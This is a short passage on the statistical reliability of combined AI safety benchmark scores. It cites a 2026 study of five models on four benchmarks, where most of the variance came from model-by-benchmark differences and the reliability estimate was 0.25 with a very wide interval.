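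A model's safety relative to other models can vary between benchmarks, just as it can between families. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyzed five models on four safety benchmarks and estimated that about 59% of the random variance came from models doing relatively well on some benchmarks and badly on others. This model-by-benchmark term is the counterpart of the family-by-model term above. The estimated reliability of a combined safety score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88. With so few models and benchmarks, the data could not show whether the combined score was unreliable or highly reliable.
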